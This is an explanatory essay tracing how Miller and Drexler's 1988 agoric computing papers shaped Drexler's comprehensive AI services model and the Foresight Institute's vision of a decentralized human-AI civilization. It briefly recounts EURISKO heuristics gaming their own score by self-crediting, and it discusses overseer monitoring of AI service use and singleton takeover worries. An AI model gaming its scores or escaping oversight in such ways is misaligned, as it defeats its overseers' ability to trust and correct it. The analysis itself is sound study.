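# Agoric Computing and Its Influence on Comprehensive AI Services and Visions of a Decentralized Civilization of Humans and AIs

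## What are agoric computing, comprehensive AI services and the Foresight vision?

Agoric computing is an approach to software design in which programs own resources and trade them with one another at prices. The computer scientist Mark S. Miller and the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in 1988 and took the name from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and marketplace. People from the same circle later made two proposals about artificial intelligence. In 2019 Drexler published a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which very advanced AI takes the form of many services instead of one machine mind. *Gaming the Future*, a later Foresight Institute book by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, describes a civilization in which humans and AIs deal with one another by consent and rely on computer security for protection.

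One everyday purchase can illustrate all three proposals. Suppose a woman buys an English translation of a forty-page Portuguese lease from a software service.

### Agoric systems

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) define an agoric system as a software system that uses market mechanisms and is built on foundations that let objects own and exchange information, access and computing resources. In such a system, the woman's lease goes to a translation program. The program pays the owner of a machine for processor time and storage, pays a second program for looking up legal terms, adds a royalty for its author, and charges her for the job. She doesn't buy a copy of the software. Miller and Drexler thought that charging per use would help occasional customers like her, because sellers of copies set prices with heavy users in mind, which drives light users away. If she owned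 the machine and all the programs, the money would only circulate inside her computer. This would use some computation, but they hoped the internal prices would still help coordinate the work.

In the 1988 papers, an *object* is a software entity of any size that keeps its own state and communicates by messages. The translation program and the legal dictionary are both objects, and a large database would be one too. *Encapsulation* means that one object cannot read or alter the inside of another. The translation program can query the dictionary, but it cannot tamper with the entries or copy the whole word list and stop paying.

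A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it, like a key that also carries the address of the door. *Capability security* is a design in which access to a resource comes only with a capability for it. Miller and Drexler list the ways one object can then gain access to another: it created the other object, its own creator had the access and built it in, or an object that had the access sent it in a message. A translator that holds only a capability for the lease cannot access the woman's bank statements unless somebody with access to them passes it on. Writers on AI, including Drexler, also use "capabilities" in an unrelated sense, to mean what an AI system is able to do.

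Using a resource means giving up its other possible uses, a loss economists call the *opportunity cost*. In a working market, a resource's price signals its opportunity cost. If processor time is expensive at noon, other programs have valuable work for it then. A translation program whose customer can wait until evening saves money by waiting, and it needs no information about what the other programs are doing.

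But making a trade has its own costs, called *transaction costs*, which include search, negotiation, accounting and establishing trust. If a dictionary entry is worth a thousandth of a cent and billing for it costs more, charging by the entry makes no sense. Miller and Drexler took this point from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate so well. They expected small objects to combine into software "firms" with little internal trading, and described the result as "islands of central direction in a sea of trade."

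### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how people develop AI systems and what the systems do for their users. Much of the earlier writing on superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities well beyond the human level, instead treated it as a rational decision-maker that acts on the world to achieve its goals. CAIS is Drexler's model of general intelligence as an expanding set of AI services, including the service of developing new services. Because it can develop new services, the whole can extend to any task without any one component that does everything. For example, if the woman's next document is in a language that no existing service handles, a development service builds a translator for it. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the slides of a talk in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G"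 in AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for an AI system that can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks). He also described the framework as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive, so it is a forecast with some advice.

Drexler uses translation as an example of a service, since the job ends once the system has translated the text it was given. A superb translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, but if developers optimized it for quality and efficiency, it would apply that knowledge only to translating. Improving the translator is a separate job for other services. On this account, a system could translate better than any human without having any plans about the world. Drexler still sees risks in a world of such services, and a section of his report covers them, including bad actors who use the services for their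 own ends.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. For example, an agent told to find an apartment in Lisbon might search listings, order translations of leases and write to landlords. CAIS includes agents as one class of product among others, but Drexler denies that progress in AI depends on them. The 1988 papers use "agent" more narrowly, to mean an object that makes business decisions for another object, such as which supplier to use. The definition of CAIS doesn't require owners, prices or payment. The woman's translation could come from a service that competes for her money, or from one department of a company that runs every service.

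### The Foresight vision

The third proposal brings back payment and ownership and adds a political aim. The revised version of *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) builds on *voluntary cooperation*, which is interaction that every party has consented to and can decline. Duettmann reasons that people want different things, future participants with artificial minds may want things that humans find alien, and nobody can settle which goals are right. However, parties tend to consent only to dealings from which they expect to gain. Duettmann concludes that, as a rule of thumb, voluntary interactions gradually move civilization toward *Pareto improvements*, changes that make at least one party better off and none worse off.

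In this setting, the woman might have an AI assistant find a translator, possibly another AI selling its services, and negotiate the price and confidentiality terms. Either side could walk away, and capability security would limit the translator's access to that one document. The sale is voluntary, and both sides expect to gain from it. But a human translator who would otherwise have had the job is left worse off without having consented, so voluntary exchange is only a rule of thumb for Pareto improvement.

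The vision also opposes a *singleton*, a single decision-maker with effective control over the whole world. The book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, gives two reasons to avoid an AGI in that position. Rival powers that expected one would have a motive to strike first, and if it did arrive, everyone's future would depend on its goals. The chapter's alternative starts from the claim that civilization is already a superintelligence, because it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions to solve problems none could solve alone. AIs would join it as further participants, each too small to dominate the rest. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies with a worry central to this plan, that AIs could respect voluntary cooperation among themselves and still act toward humans as an unchecked government.

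### People and institutions

In a podcast interview published by Agoric, a company he co-founded, Miller recalls meeting Drexler at a conference on space industrialization in Princeton, probably in 1979. Miller was working with Ted Nelson on Xanadu, an early project for worldwide hypertext publishing, and Drexler was giving a talk on solar sails for spacecraft. Later, when Miller was explaining encapsulation, Drexler remarked that it sounded like Friedrich Hayek's explanation of why property rights are useful. Hayek, a Nobel-winning economist, had observed that people make plans without knowing one another's plans, and that separate property keeps those plans from conflicting. Miller says Drexler's remark did more than any other moment to bring about the agoric work. He was recalling it decades afterward, but his account is consistent with the 1988 acknowledgments, in which he and Drexler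 date their exploration of computational markets from 1983 and single out Hayek among the people who inspired it.

Miller worked at Xerox PARC, the copier company's research center in Palo Alto. Drexler, best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, studied at MIT, where the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised his doctorate. The 1988 paper credits Xerox PARC, MIT and the Foresight Institute, among others, with making the research possible. According to the Foresight Institute, Christine Peterson and Drexler founded it in 1986, two years before the paper, so its connection to agoric computing dates back to the published papers.

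Miller continued working on the security side of the program. He designed programming languages around capabilities, worked as a research scientist at Google, and became chief scientist of Agoric, which builds tools for smart contracts (agreements that software carries out). The author biographies for Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* also list him as a senior fellow of the institute. Drexler went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published his report on CAIS. Peterson, a former president of Foresight, writes on nanotechnology and computer security for general readers. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, studied philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics with a focus on AI safety.

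The Foresight book includes Drexler's ideas, though he is not an author. Duettmann writes in her acknowledgments that Miller originally collaborated with Drexler to work out the key ideas of "Paretotopia," the book's name for its hoped-for future.

### Chronology

- 1988: *The Ecology of Computation*, a volume that Bernardo Huberman edited, carries three papers by Miller and Drexler. The list that Agoric keeps of them describes *Markets and Computation* as the general framework, *Incentive Engineering* as a set of algorithms for allocating processor time and storage, and *Comparative Ecology* as a comparison of evolutionary models.
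- 1997: Miller and colleagues at the company Electric Communities create E, a programming language for secure distributed computing.
- 2006: Miller completes a doctoral thesis at Johns Hopkins on access control and concurrency, *Robust Composition*.
- December 2016 to November 2018: Drexler circulates the text of his CAIS report as a series of online drafts, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers.
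- March 2017: Peterson, Miller and Duettmann present a paper on decentralized approaches to cyber, nanotechnology and AGI risks at a colloquium in Los Angeles, as Foresight Institute reports. The Foresight vision and CAIS were therefore taking shape in the same years.
- January 2019: Drexler presents CAIS in Puerto Rico on the 3rd, and the Future of Humanity Institute publishes the report.
- July 2022: *Gaming the Future* is in circulation by the 6th, the date of Bayesian Investor's reply.
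- 2023: Drexler returns to his report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He judges that its abstract model fits the facts quite well, although large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots, had diverged far from anything he anticipated.
- October 2024: Duettmann begins to publish the revised version of the book on the forum LessWrong, partly as background to the grants that Foresight gives for work on AI.

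### Arguments and analogies

Shared authors and vocabulary are good evidence that ideas passed from the 1988 papers to the later proposals, but they are no evidence that the reasons for those ideas also carry over. An argument applies to a new case only if its premises hold there. An analogy only suggests what to look for in the new case, and it may not be there.

Suppose processor time is scarce, its price reflects what other users would give for it, and the translation program responds to that price. Processor time then tends to go where it is worth more. Now suppose one company owns the machines, the translator and the dictionary, and allocates processor time on a fixed schedule. Describing the programs as cooperating specialists may still be illuminating, but the argument about prices doesn't apply because there are no prices. It would apply again if the company introduced internal charges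 and let its programs respond to them, even if nothing else about the company changed.

In 1988, Miller and Drexler compared computer memory to land and processor time to labor, but called the parallels rough. They noted, for example, that a new human translator needs years of training, whereas a specialized program can be copied almost instantly. They also conceded that the success of human markets did not prove that simple programs could take part in a market, since human traders are intelligent, and that the case for agoric systems "cannot rest on analogy alone." So they looked for evidence, including auctions that Spencer Star had run among software traders with simple decision rules, which he found were about as efficient as comparable auctions among people.

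One can break the 1988 case for agoric computing into six conditions: knowledge is dispersed among many parties, their property is secure, prices are informative, traders are competent, the system is large enough for the benefits of trading to exceed its overhead, and humans have the purchasing power to direct it. CAIS and the Foresight civilization should be judged by the same conditions, and either may meet only some of them. For example, AI services under one owner could have dispersed knowledge but no prices, and a market of AIs with excellent prices could still have few human customers.

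## What did the 1988 papers argue, and what must be true for the argument to hold?

The 1988 argument begins with a problem that programmers had already partly solved. According to *Markets and Computation*, the first programs were small enough for one person to plan in full. Larger programs had many parts, and bugs appeared when one part changed data that another relied on. Encapsulation prevented this, and because it resembled Hayek's account of property, Miller and Drexler concluded that computer science had reinvented property rights.

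But it had done so only for data. Operating systems still handed out processor time and memory by general rules. A round-robin scheduler, for example, gives every running process an equal turn. If four people run one process each, each gets a quarter of the processor time. If one of them starts six more, that person gets seven turns in ten and the others get one each. Miller and Drexler saw this as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone who shares a resource has a reason to overuse it.

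### Dispersed knowledge and prices

Whoever writes the scheduler would not know enough to write a better rule. A program's own programmer knows whether it could trade memory for speed, or whether its result can wait until tomorrow. In a large network, thousands of programmers each know a little of this, and the machines differ as well. *Markets and Computation* therefore proposes to leave decisions about resources to the objects, since programmers can build what they know into them. This decentralized planning draws on more minds and more information than a central plan does.

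Those separate decisions still have to be coordinated. Miller and Drexler saw no moral case for the freedom of simple programs, so they thought it made sense to trust objects with resources only if the objects' choices would serve the rest of the system. Prices were supposed to ensure this. Suppose the translation program from the earlier example pays three cents for processor time and two cents for dictionary lookups, and sells the finished page for eight. If the market works, those resources would have been worth about five cents to other programs. The customer values the page at eight cents or more. The translator has therefore added at least three cents of value, as judged by the rest of the system. If it could sell the page for only four cents, it would destroy value and lose money.

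So the translator can follow a simple rule and sell for more than its inputs cost. Miller and Drexler took from Hayek the idea that prices mainly help people decide what to do, and only secondarily make them work harder. This idea suits software well because nobody needs to motivate a program.

The rule works well only when prices are close to costs. If the dictionary had no competitors and charged six cents for lookups that cost it two, the translator would turn down a page worth eight cents, even though producing it would use only five cents' worth of resources.

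Prices can also settle technical questions that programmers usually settle once and for all. One of them is when a program should store a result instead of computing it again. The paper's rule is to store it whenever

cost of storage per hour < requests per hour × cost of recomputing the result.

If a program gets twenty requests an hour for a result that costs a tenth of a cent to recompute, storing the result is worth up to two cents an hour. If other programs bid the price of memory up to three cents, the program should delete its copy, which frees memory for them. If the price of processor time then doubles, the copy is worth four cents an hour and the program should store it again. The program responds to shortages elsewhere in the system with no information about them except the prices of memory and processor time.

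### Two computers and two tasks

Miller and Drexler's clearest example is their criticism of Enterprise, a system by Thomas Malone and colleagues for distributing tasks among networked workstations. In Enterprise, a machine with a task to run requests bids from other machines. Each bid is an estimate of when the task would be finished, with no price attached, and the earliest estimate usually wins.

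Suppose there are two computers. One is a Vax 780 with an array processor, which is extra hardware for calculations on long lists of numbers. The other is a slower Vax 750 without one. A high-priority program that proves theorems and a lower-priority simulation of fluid flow are both waiting to run. Both would do better on the 780, but the simulation would do far better because it can use the array processor. *Markets and Computation* gives no numbers for this example. For illustration, let each computer's value to each task be the most the task's user would pay for it, in dollars.

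| Task | Value of running on the 780 | Value of running on the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 10 | 9 |
| Fluid simulation | 8 | 1 |

Because of the theorem prover's priority, Enterprise would give it the 780 and give the simulation the 750, for a total value of 10 + 1 = 11. Swapping the machines would raise the total to 9 + 8 = 17.

Prices can bring about the swap. The theorem prover loses $1 of value by moving to the 750, so it should move if the 750 is cheaper by more than $1. The simulation gains $7 from the 780, so it should pay for the 780 if the extra charge is less than $7. Any price gap between $1 and $7 therefore puts each task on the right machine. At a gap of $4, the theorem prover saves $4 and gives up $1, while the simulation pays $4 more and gains $7, so each is $3 better off. At a gap of $1.50, the theorem prover is only 50 cents better off and the simulation $5.50.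 The total improvement is $6 in both cases, and the gap only changes how the two share it. If the theorem prover is already running on the 780, the simulation can pay it to move.

A central scheduler that had all four values would also reach 17. Enterprise misses it because it gives each task a single priority number, which can't show how much more valuable one machine is to that task than another. A better rule would be easy to write for two tasks, but with a hundred tasks and twenty machines, the scheduler would need two thousand values. Some of these would change as the work went on, and users would have reason to exaggerate them. In a market, each task only has to compare twenty prices with its own twenty values, and anyone who exaggerates has to pay for it. So the example supports markets over a crude scheduler at any size, but over a good scheduler only when the system is large.

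### Where the prices would come from

The example assumes that prices have already been set. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) worked out how a new system could get its initial prices. They wanted the price of using an object to reflect the real cost of using it, so that other objects could make sensible decisions.

The 1988 papers proposed auctioning processor time slice by slice. The highest bidder gets the slice and pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a program does best to bid what the slice is worth to it. Suppose a slice is worth five cents to a program. If the next bid is three cents, the program pays three whether it bids four or five. But if a rival bids four and a half, the program loses the slice by bidding four and wins it by bidding five, still paying less than the slice is worth to it.

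When processor time is auctioned, a program has to be running to raise its bid, but it has to win the auction to run. Drexler and Miller's solution was to put bids on "escalators" that raise them automatically at a fixed rate until they win. If the price holds steady at ten units and a program's bids rise by one unit per time slice, the program gets about one slice in ten.

Objects would pay rent for storage out of the fees they earn, and the owner of the space would evict any that couldn't pay. This would do the job of garbage collection, which is to clear out data that no program needs any more. Drexler and Miller applied it to a case that ordinary methods handle badly, a ring of useless objects on several companies' machines, each referring to the next. One way to discover that nothing outside the ring uses it is to move all the objects onto one machine, but the companies may not trust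 one another enough for that. Under a rent system, the ring would soon be evicted because it has no income, so nobody would need to discover that it is unused.

Rent is harder to arrange when several programs need to keep the same object. Suppose three programs split a rent of thirty cents equally. If two of them route their requests through a middleman, the middleman counts as one client and pays fifteen cents. Those two then pay seven and a half cents each, and the third pays fifteen. Each program also has an incentive to let the others pay, as with any public good. Drexler and Miller proposed treating the payments as an investment, which later users repay through a surcharge. They showed that a program then does best to report its expected use accurately, provided the other programs' reports are accurate too. A program that can tell in which direction the others' reports are wrong may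 do better by misstating its own.

Many of these procedures also assume that objects can trust one another to follow them, although an object could profit by embezzling the money it handles. "Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management" prints code for the most intricate procedure and notes that the code had not been run. The paper offers all of the procedures as a starting point. It does show that charging for resources doesn't automatically produce good prices, and that somebody has to design the charges carefully.

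### Why market rules would favor cooperation

Prices give an honest object a reason to serve others, but they don't explain why a population of programs would stay honest when rival programmers keep changing them. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) argues on evolutionary grounds that a system's basic rules determine which strategies spread in it, so a designer who picks the right rules can expect useful behavior without planning it.

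The 1988 papers start from computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But Axelrod's programs played each other for about two hundred rounds and could react to earlier moves. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

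This follows from the scores. Over 200 rounds, a program that always defects scores 1,000 points against one that always cooperates, but only 204 against Tit for Tat and 200 against another defector. Two copies of Tit for Tat score 600 each. Defectors therefore do very well while there are many programs to exploit, but they drive those programs out and are left to play each other and Tit for Tat. In a population of defectors, Tit for Tat scores higher than the defectors once about one opponent in 400 also plays it. Miller and Drexler call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if no other strategy can invade a population that it dominates. They found that stable strategies in Axelrod's game must be nice, meaning that they never defect first, and must also retaliate.

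In biology, by contrast, animals have to eat other organisms, and no rule stops them from using force. Predators therefore evolve better ways to catch prey, prey evolve better ways to escape, and both devote more and more resources to the contest. *Comparative Ecology* describes the strategy that biology favors as "teeth and armor." Plants also compete, for light. Trees grow enormous trunks only to rise above their neighbors. If plants cooperated, they could stay as low as grass and store their energy as sugar or starch.

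A market forbids taking things by force. Police enforce that rule imperfectly in human society, but encapsulation can make theft impossible in software. An object that needs something it can't make must then receive it as a gift or buy it. Objects that give their resources away gradually lose influence, so others can't live on gifts for long. They have to trade, which requires having something others want. Sellers still compete, but to be the better partner for their customers.

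Fraud is still possible. Dishonest sellers do well at first, when many buyers are careless. Careful buyers then do better than careless ones, and the dishonest sellers run out of customers. Miller and Drexler expected "productive and wary" objects to win in the end. The rules can help by protecting trademarks, because buyers can avoid a cheat or return to a good seller only if nobody can trade under another's name.

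Miller and Drexler's example from computing is EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that made discoveries by evolving rules of thumb, or heuristics. Some heuristics dealt with a subject such as war games, and others created and judged heuristics. Each had a score for how "interesting" it was, and heuristics with higher scores got more processor time. During one run, a heuristic reached the top score merely by listing itself as a creator of whatever the system rated interesting. Lenat dealt with such parasites by tuning the heuristics by hand and protecting some of the judging heuristics from change. Miller and Drexler objected that the protected heuristics could no longer improve.

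They thought the flaw was that a heuristic could create a claim on resources out of nothing. Banning self-praise wouldn't help much, because two heuristics could praise each other. They proposed charging for everything in a currency that heuristics can pass on but never create. Suppose two parasites have ten units between them and their processor time costs one unit a round. However often they pay each other, they will run out of money after ten rounds unless somebody outside the pair pays them for something. The same holds for a conspiracy of any size, so the system can stop a conspiracy without detecting it.

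Heuristics spend currency on processor time, so someone has to put currency back into the system, and whoever does so decides what the heuristics compete to do. In an open system with real money, that would be the human users. *Comparative Ecology* describes people as the ultimate source and drain of the funds. An object could get all its income from other objects, but that money would still have to come from a person who paid an object earlier in the chain.

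The part about theft seems sound to me only in one sense.

Blocking theft may still leave other ways to profit at another's expense. Miller and Drexler list fraud, economic fluctuations, monopolies and public goods as problems that no simple rule can exclude, and they call many of the paper's claims "initial hypotheses to be tested."

Miller and Drexler's evidence about biology is also thin. It rests partly on the diagrams in textbooks, which show who eats whom in ecology and trade in economics. Phelps and Russell, in *Economic Drivers of Biological Complexity*, give cooperation a much larger part in nature, tracing the major transitions of evolution to cooperation among simpler units, which then specialized. Miller and Drexler knew of such cases, including the mitochondria inside animal cells, but regarded them as islands of cooperation connected by predation. A more cooperative picture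 of nature would weaken their contrast between nature and markets, but not their point about force.

Selection may also be slow. *Market Force, Ecology, and Evolution* (Farmer 1999) treated financial markets as an ecology of trading strategies and estimated that such a market takes years to decades to become efficient. Farmer also found that many value-investing strategies, which buy whatever looks underpriced, fail to bring prices into line with values. Software traders might adapt faster than people, but competition among traders doesn't guarantee informative prices.

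Finally, selection works by letting unsuccessful market participants go bankrupt. Miller and Drexler could accept this easily because, as they noted, these participants were not people and bankruptcy would not hurt them.

### The marketplace of mind

Section 6.2 of *Markets and Computation*, "The marketplace of mind," applies the argument to artificial intelligence. Miller and Drexler thought that an agoric system would work without AI but might speed AI's progress. At the time, many researchers built AI by writing down what experts knew, and they were held back by how slowly they could collect that knowledge. That knowledge was spread across society, so Miller and Drexler wanted to pay people to contribute it.

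Miller and Drexler proposed that people sell services based on their knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, which a buyer could pass on to everyone else. For example, a pharmacist could write a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations and charge for each check without revealing the rules it uses. Over time, others would learn the same rules, and competition would push the fee down toward the cost of computing.

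Miller and Drexler then make the larger claim that the whole system would become intelligent, as well as the objects in it. They argue that human society is the most intelligent system now known. Guided by market incentives, people with different knowledge and skills together achieve things that only a superhuman genius could achieve alone. Miller and Drexler ask what individual could match the computer industry, which is only a small part of society.

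They also answer several objections. Society is badly organized and slow to change, but so is the brain, whose basic structure has barely changed over long stretches of evolution. Committees, crowds and electorates often behave stupidly, but a person has intestines as well as a brain, and nobody judges a person's intelligence by the intestines. Individuals can do some things that groups can't, but not speaking Urdu didn't make Newton stupid.

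Miller and Drexler separate intelligence from individuality, consciousness and will, so a society can be intelligent without having a single mind. Somebody who takes an intelligence test works toward goals that the tester has set, in the time the tester allows. Similarly, individuals can set goals for a society and provide the resources, and one can judge its intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By this measure a market can be highly intelligent even though, as a whole, it typically has no goals.

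This distinction is useful, but it establishes less than it may seem to. The parts of such a system do have goals, which the paper says will differ. The measure also leaves open whose goals the system will serve, except that they will be the goals of those who provide the resources. The reply about intestines is weak because it lets a defender credit society with its successes and blame its failures on some other part of it. The computer industry consists of intelligent people, so its achievements are poor evidence about what a market of simple programs could do.

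### What the authors did not claim

Miller and Drexler recommended importing economic models into computing wholesale, "at least on a trial basis." They thought coordination was basically the same problem in both fields, and that the differences between the fields could help or hinder a borrowed model, so an arrangement that fails among people might succeed among programs. As evidence beyond analogy, they pointed to their procedures for managing processor time and storage and to the auctions among simple traders.

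*Markets and Computation* asks in Section 7 why nobody had built an agoric system if the idea was good and fairly obvious, and gives three reasons. First, better programming tools had allowed small groups of people who trusted one another to write larger and larger programs, so nobody urgently needed a market. Second, in small systems, the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighs the benefits. Third, the large research networks served universities and governments, where people who wrote useful software were rewarded with reputation.

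Two earlier schemes were partial attempts at a market, but in neither did independently written programs trade on their own account. Ivan Sutherland had described a scheme in which users bid on paper for computer time, using tokens allotted by priority. A user who was outbid could try for an hour that took fewer tokens, but users could not trade tokens or lower a bid. Harris, Yu and Harris had used simulated prices to schedule factory orders, and their program could schedule a 150-step order across 90 resources in under a minute.

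The three reasons would explain the absence of agoric systems, but so would the simpler possibility that such systems aren't worth building. The reason about size is the most useful because one can test it. If it is right, markets should become worthwhile as computer systems grow and serve more owners with different aims. Miller and Drexler thought that some systems of 1988 were probably large enough already, but they left the threshold to be found through experience. They argued that even heavy overhead would be acceptable if the alternative was to do the wrong thing efficiently.

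### The six conditions

None of the three papers lists its premises, so the six conditions below are a reconstruction. The two-computer example shows what goes wrong when each condition fails.

*Dispersed knowledge* comes from section 3.4 of *Markets and Computation*, which describes thousands of programmers who each know something about the tradeoffs and priorities of their own programs. If one scheduler knew all four values in the example, it could assign the machines correctly by itself, and a market would only add overhead.

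The condition of *protected property* comes from section 4.1, which warns that without secure encapsulation, theft would be rampant and objects could not trust even their own future behavior. If the simulation could seize the 780, it would have no reason to pay for it, and it would take the machine even when the theorem prover needed it more. The selection argument also depends on this condition, since predators do well wherever force is profitable.

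Section 3.3 attributes the power of the simple profit rule to informative prices, which summarize what resources are worth elsewhere. In the example, the 780 must cost between $1 and $7 more than the 750 for the rule to put the two tasks on different machines. If the difference is 50 cents, both tasks are more profitable on the 780. If a monopolist charges $8 more for the 780, both are more profitable on the 750, and the better machine stands idle.

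Section 3.6 discusses *competent traders* and how simple an object can be while still taking part in a market. A theorem prover that always chose the faster machine, whatever the price, would stay on the 780, and the total would stay at 11. Miller and Drexler answered that a simple object could leave such decisions to a more sophisticated business agent, and that competition would weed out objects with bad agents.

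*Sufficient scale* comes from section 3.5, on transaction costs. The swap is worth $6 to the two tasks together. If finding the other party, agreeing on a price and recording the payment costs $7, the tasks should stay where they are. The condition therefore applies to the size of the trades as well as the size of the system.

*Human purchasing power* comes from section 5.4 of *Comparative Ecology*, on people as the source of funds, and from the statement in *Markets and Computation* that consumer choice can make these markets serve human purposes. The values in the example are amounts that users would pay. If the simulation's user had only 50 cents, the swap would not happen, however much the result mattered to that user. In 1988 the condition hardly needed stating, because people owned the machines and the money. But the other five conditions could all hold in a market where software owned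 nearly everything, and the machines would then go mostly to the uses that software would pay the most for.

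## What did comprehensive AI services take from agoric computing?

Agoric systems and CAIS both consist of specialized programs that use one another's work. In the 1988 design, prices coordinate the programs and people supply the money. Drexler kept the specialized programs in 2019, but CAIS doesn't depend on prices. He drew most of it from the way engineers develop software and machine learning systems.

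### How the services model works

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that machines better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion." Later writers on AI risk usually imagined this happening inside a single system that rewrites itself. Drexler was responding to this picture of how AI could far exceed human abilities. He accepts Good's feedback process but does not think it requires a single system.

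Drexler starts from the premise that if advances in AI allow people to automate any human task, they also allow people to automate AI research, which consists of human tasks such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. By 2019, researchers had software that searched for network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what it would search through.

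As developers automate more of this work, each improvement can speed up the next. For example, a program that searches for network designs might produce a better code-writing system, which engineers could then use to write a better search program. Both programs would have improved without either modifying itself. In Drexler's model, improvement is spread across the whole research process in this way.

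Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. This lets him treat general intelligence as a service too, because in software one system can develop a new ability and put it in a different system. Development services can also work on one another, so the regress of developers needing developers is, as Drexler puts it, "loopy, not infinite."

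The products of this process include agents, such as self-driving cars. A self-driving car doesn't have to learn while it drives. Its developers can collect data from many cars, train a new version, test it and send it out as an update. Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because learning and skill go together in humans. Even in humans, though, an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems.

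Drexler concludes that self-improving general agents would offer customers little that services couldn't, a claim that depends on whether specialized services can compete with one large system. He still thinks somebody will probably build such an agent unless others actively prevent it, because the wish to create one is so widespread.

### Matching a new task to a service

When there are a very large number of services, a customer needs a way to find the right one. In chapter 39 of his report, Drexler proposes using *embeddings* for this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a sentence or a task. Similar things have similar lists, so they are close together if the numbers are treated as coordinates. A neural network, which is a program that learns from examples by adjusting its internal numbers, works out the lists during training. The lists are usually long,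 and most of the numbers in them have no simple meaning.

Machine translation shows what embeddings can capture. Google researchers trained one network to translate in both directions between twelve pairs of languages. Partway through a translation, the network represents the sentence as numbers. The researchers found that these representations were close together for sentences with the same meaning, even in different languages, and far apart for sentences with different meanings. Drexler infers that the network represents meaning in a form largely independent of any one language.

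Chapter 39 extends this idea to work. Tasks and services have positions in the same space, and each task goes to a nearby service. Suppose the woman who bought the Portuguese translation now has a lease in Mirandese, a minority language of northeastern Portugal. In this example, each position is simplified to two numbers from 0 to 10, one for how much legal language the text contains and one for how far its language is from Portuguese.

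| Task or service | Position | Distance from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the Mirandese lease | (9, 3) | 0 |
| Portuguese legal translator | (9, 0) | 3 |
| Basque legal translator | (9, 10) | 7 |
| Portuguese general translator | (2, 0) | 7.6 |

The Portuguese legal translator is the nearest service and might produce a rough draft. But if experience shows that services do poor work on tasks more than one unit away, the woman needs a new service. Development services also have positions, so the same sort of search can find one that builds translators for little-used languages.

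That development service might ask her what she needs the translation for, then train a copy of the Portuguese legal translator on Mirandese texts. Other services could test the result for mistakes. The new translator would take position (9, 3), ready for the next customer with a Mirandese lease. Its developers would keep monitoring it and use customers' complaints to improve later versions. Drexler describes this as "tiling" the space of tasks with services. Once the services cover the space, they can together do any task.

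He also suggests that overseers could watch which parts of the space a system uses. A system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using services for making neurotoxins that could go into food, the overseers could receive a warning, even if they couldn't interpret its internal calculations.

### What distance leaves out

Search was one of the transaction costs that concerned Miller and Drexler in 1988, and embeddings could greatly reduce this cost. Buyers in an agoric system could use embeddings to find sellers and then compare prices. In chapter 39, Drexler proposes that proximity can "help match tasks to candidate services at scale," which leaves room for another mechanism, such as price, to choose among the candidates.

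But distance can't allocate scarce resources, which is the main job of a price. Suppose two customers both want a Mirandese lease translated tonight, and only one translation can get processor time. The first customer has to sign in the morning and would pay $40. The second is curious about an old family document and would pay $2. Their tasks are at the same position, and the same service suits both. In an agoric system, the price would rise above $2 and the second customer would wait. An embedding could include a number for urgency, but customers would have to report it themselves, and they could claim to be in a hurry without paying anything.

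The same difficulty arises with the theorem prover and the fluid simulation from 1988, because a system that finds the best machine for each task would send both to the faster computer.

CAIS therefore needs another way to allocate scarce resources, and Drexler gives this job to managers. In automated AI research, some managers are software that uses people's judgments of the results to direct resources toward productive work. In his example of medical research, managers compare proposals by technical merit and by their costs and benefits to people. Hospitals and funding agencies already work this way, often successfully.

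This is the central direction that Coase found inside firms. The 1988 argument gives no reason to expect it to work well for every service in a society, and some reason to doubt it, because the managers would have to know what millions of users know about their own needs. CAIS could still work if the managers were good enough, or if prices outside the system gave them the information. But in 1988, prices were the main explanation of how independent programs could serve the rest of the system. If matching and management replace prices, CAIS can be said to descend from agoric computing in its picture of many cooperating specialists, but not in its reason for expecting them to cooperate well.

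### What became of costs, knowledge and property

The report often discusses costs, but usually as a tool for developers. Drexler argues that strong pressure to save resources can make a system safer by removing abilities its task doesn't need. An efficient translator doesn't need to be able to plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car doesn't need room for a busload of passengers.

Suppose a developer scores each design for a translator by its quality minus a weight times the computation it uses. Design A has a quality of 90 and uses 10 units of computation. Design B has a quality of 92 and uses 30 units, partly because it builds detailed models of its customers' finances. At a weight of 0.05, A scores 89.5 and B scores 90.5, so the developer picks B. At a weight of 0.2, A scores 88 and B scores 86, so the developer picks A.

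In an agoric system, the weight would be the market price of computation. If that price were 0.05, using 0.2 instead would be a mistake, because customers would lose two points of quality to save one point's worth of computation. For Drexler, it could be a sensible precaution, since the weighting "need not reflect external economic costs" and developers can choose it to shape the system. The weight works like a price inside the calculation, but it doesn't reflect what anyone else needs.

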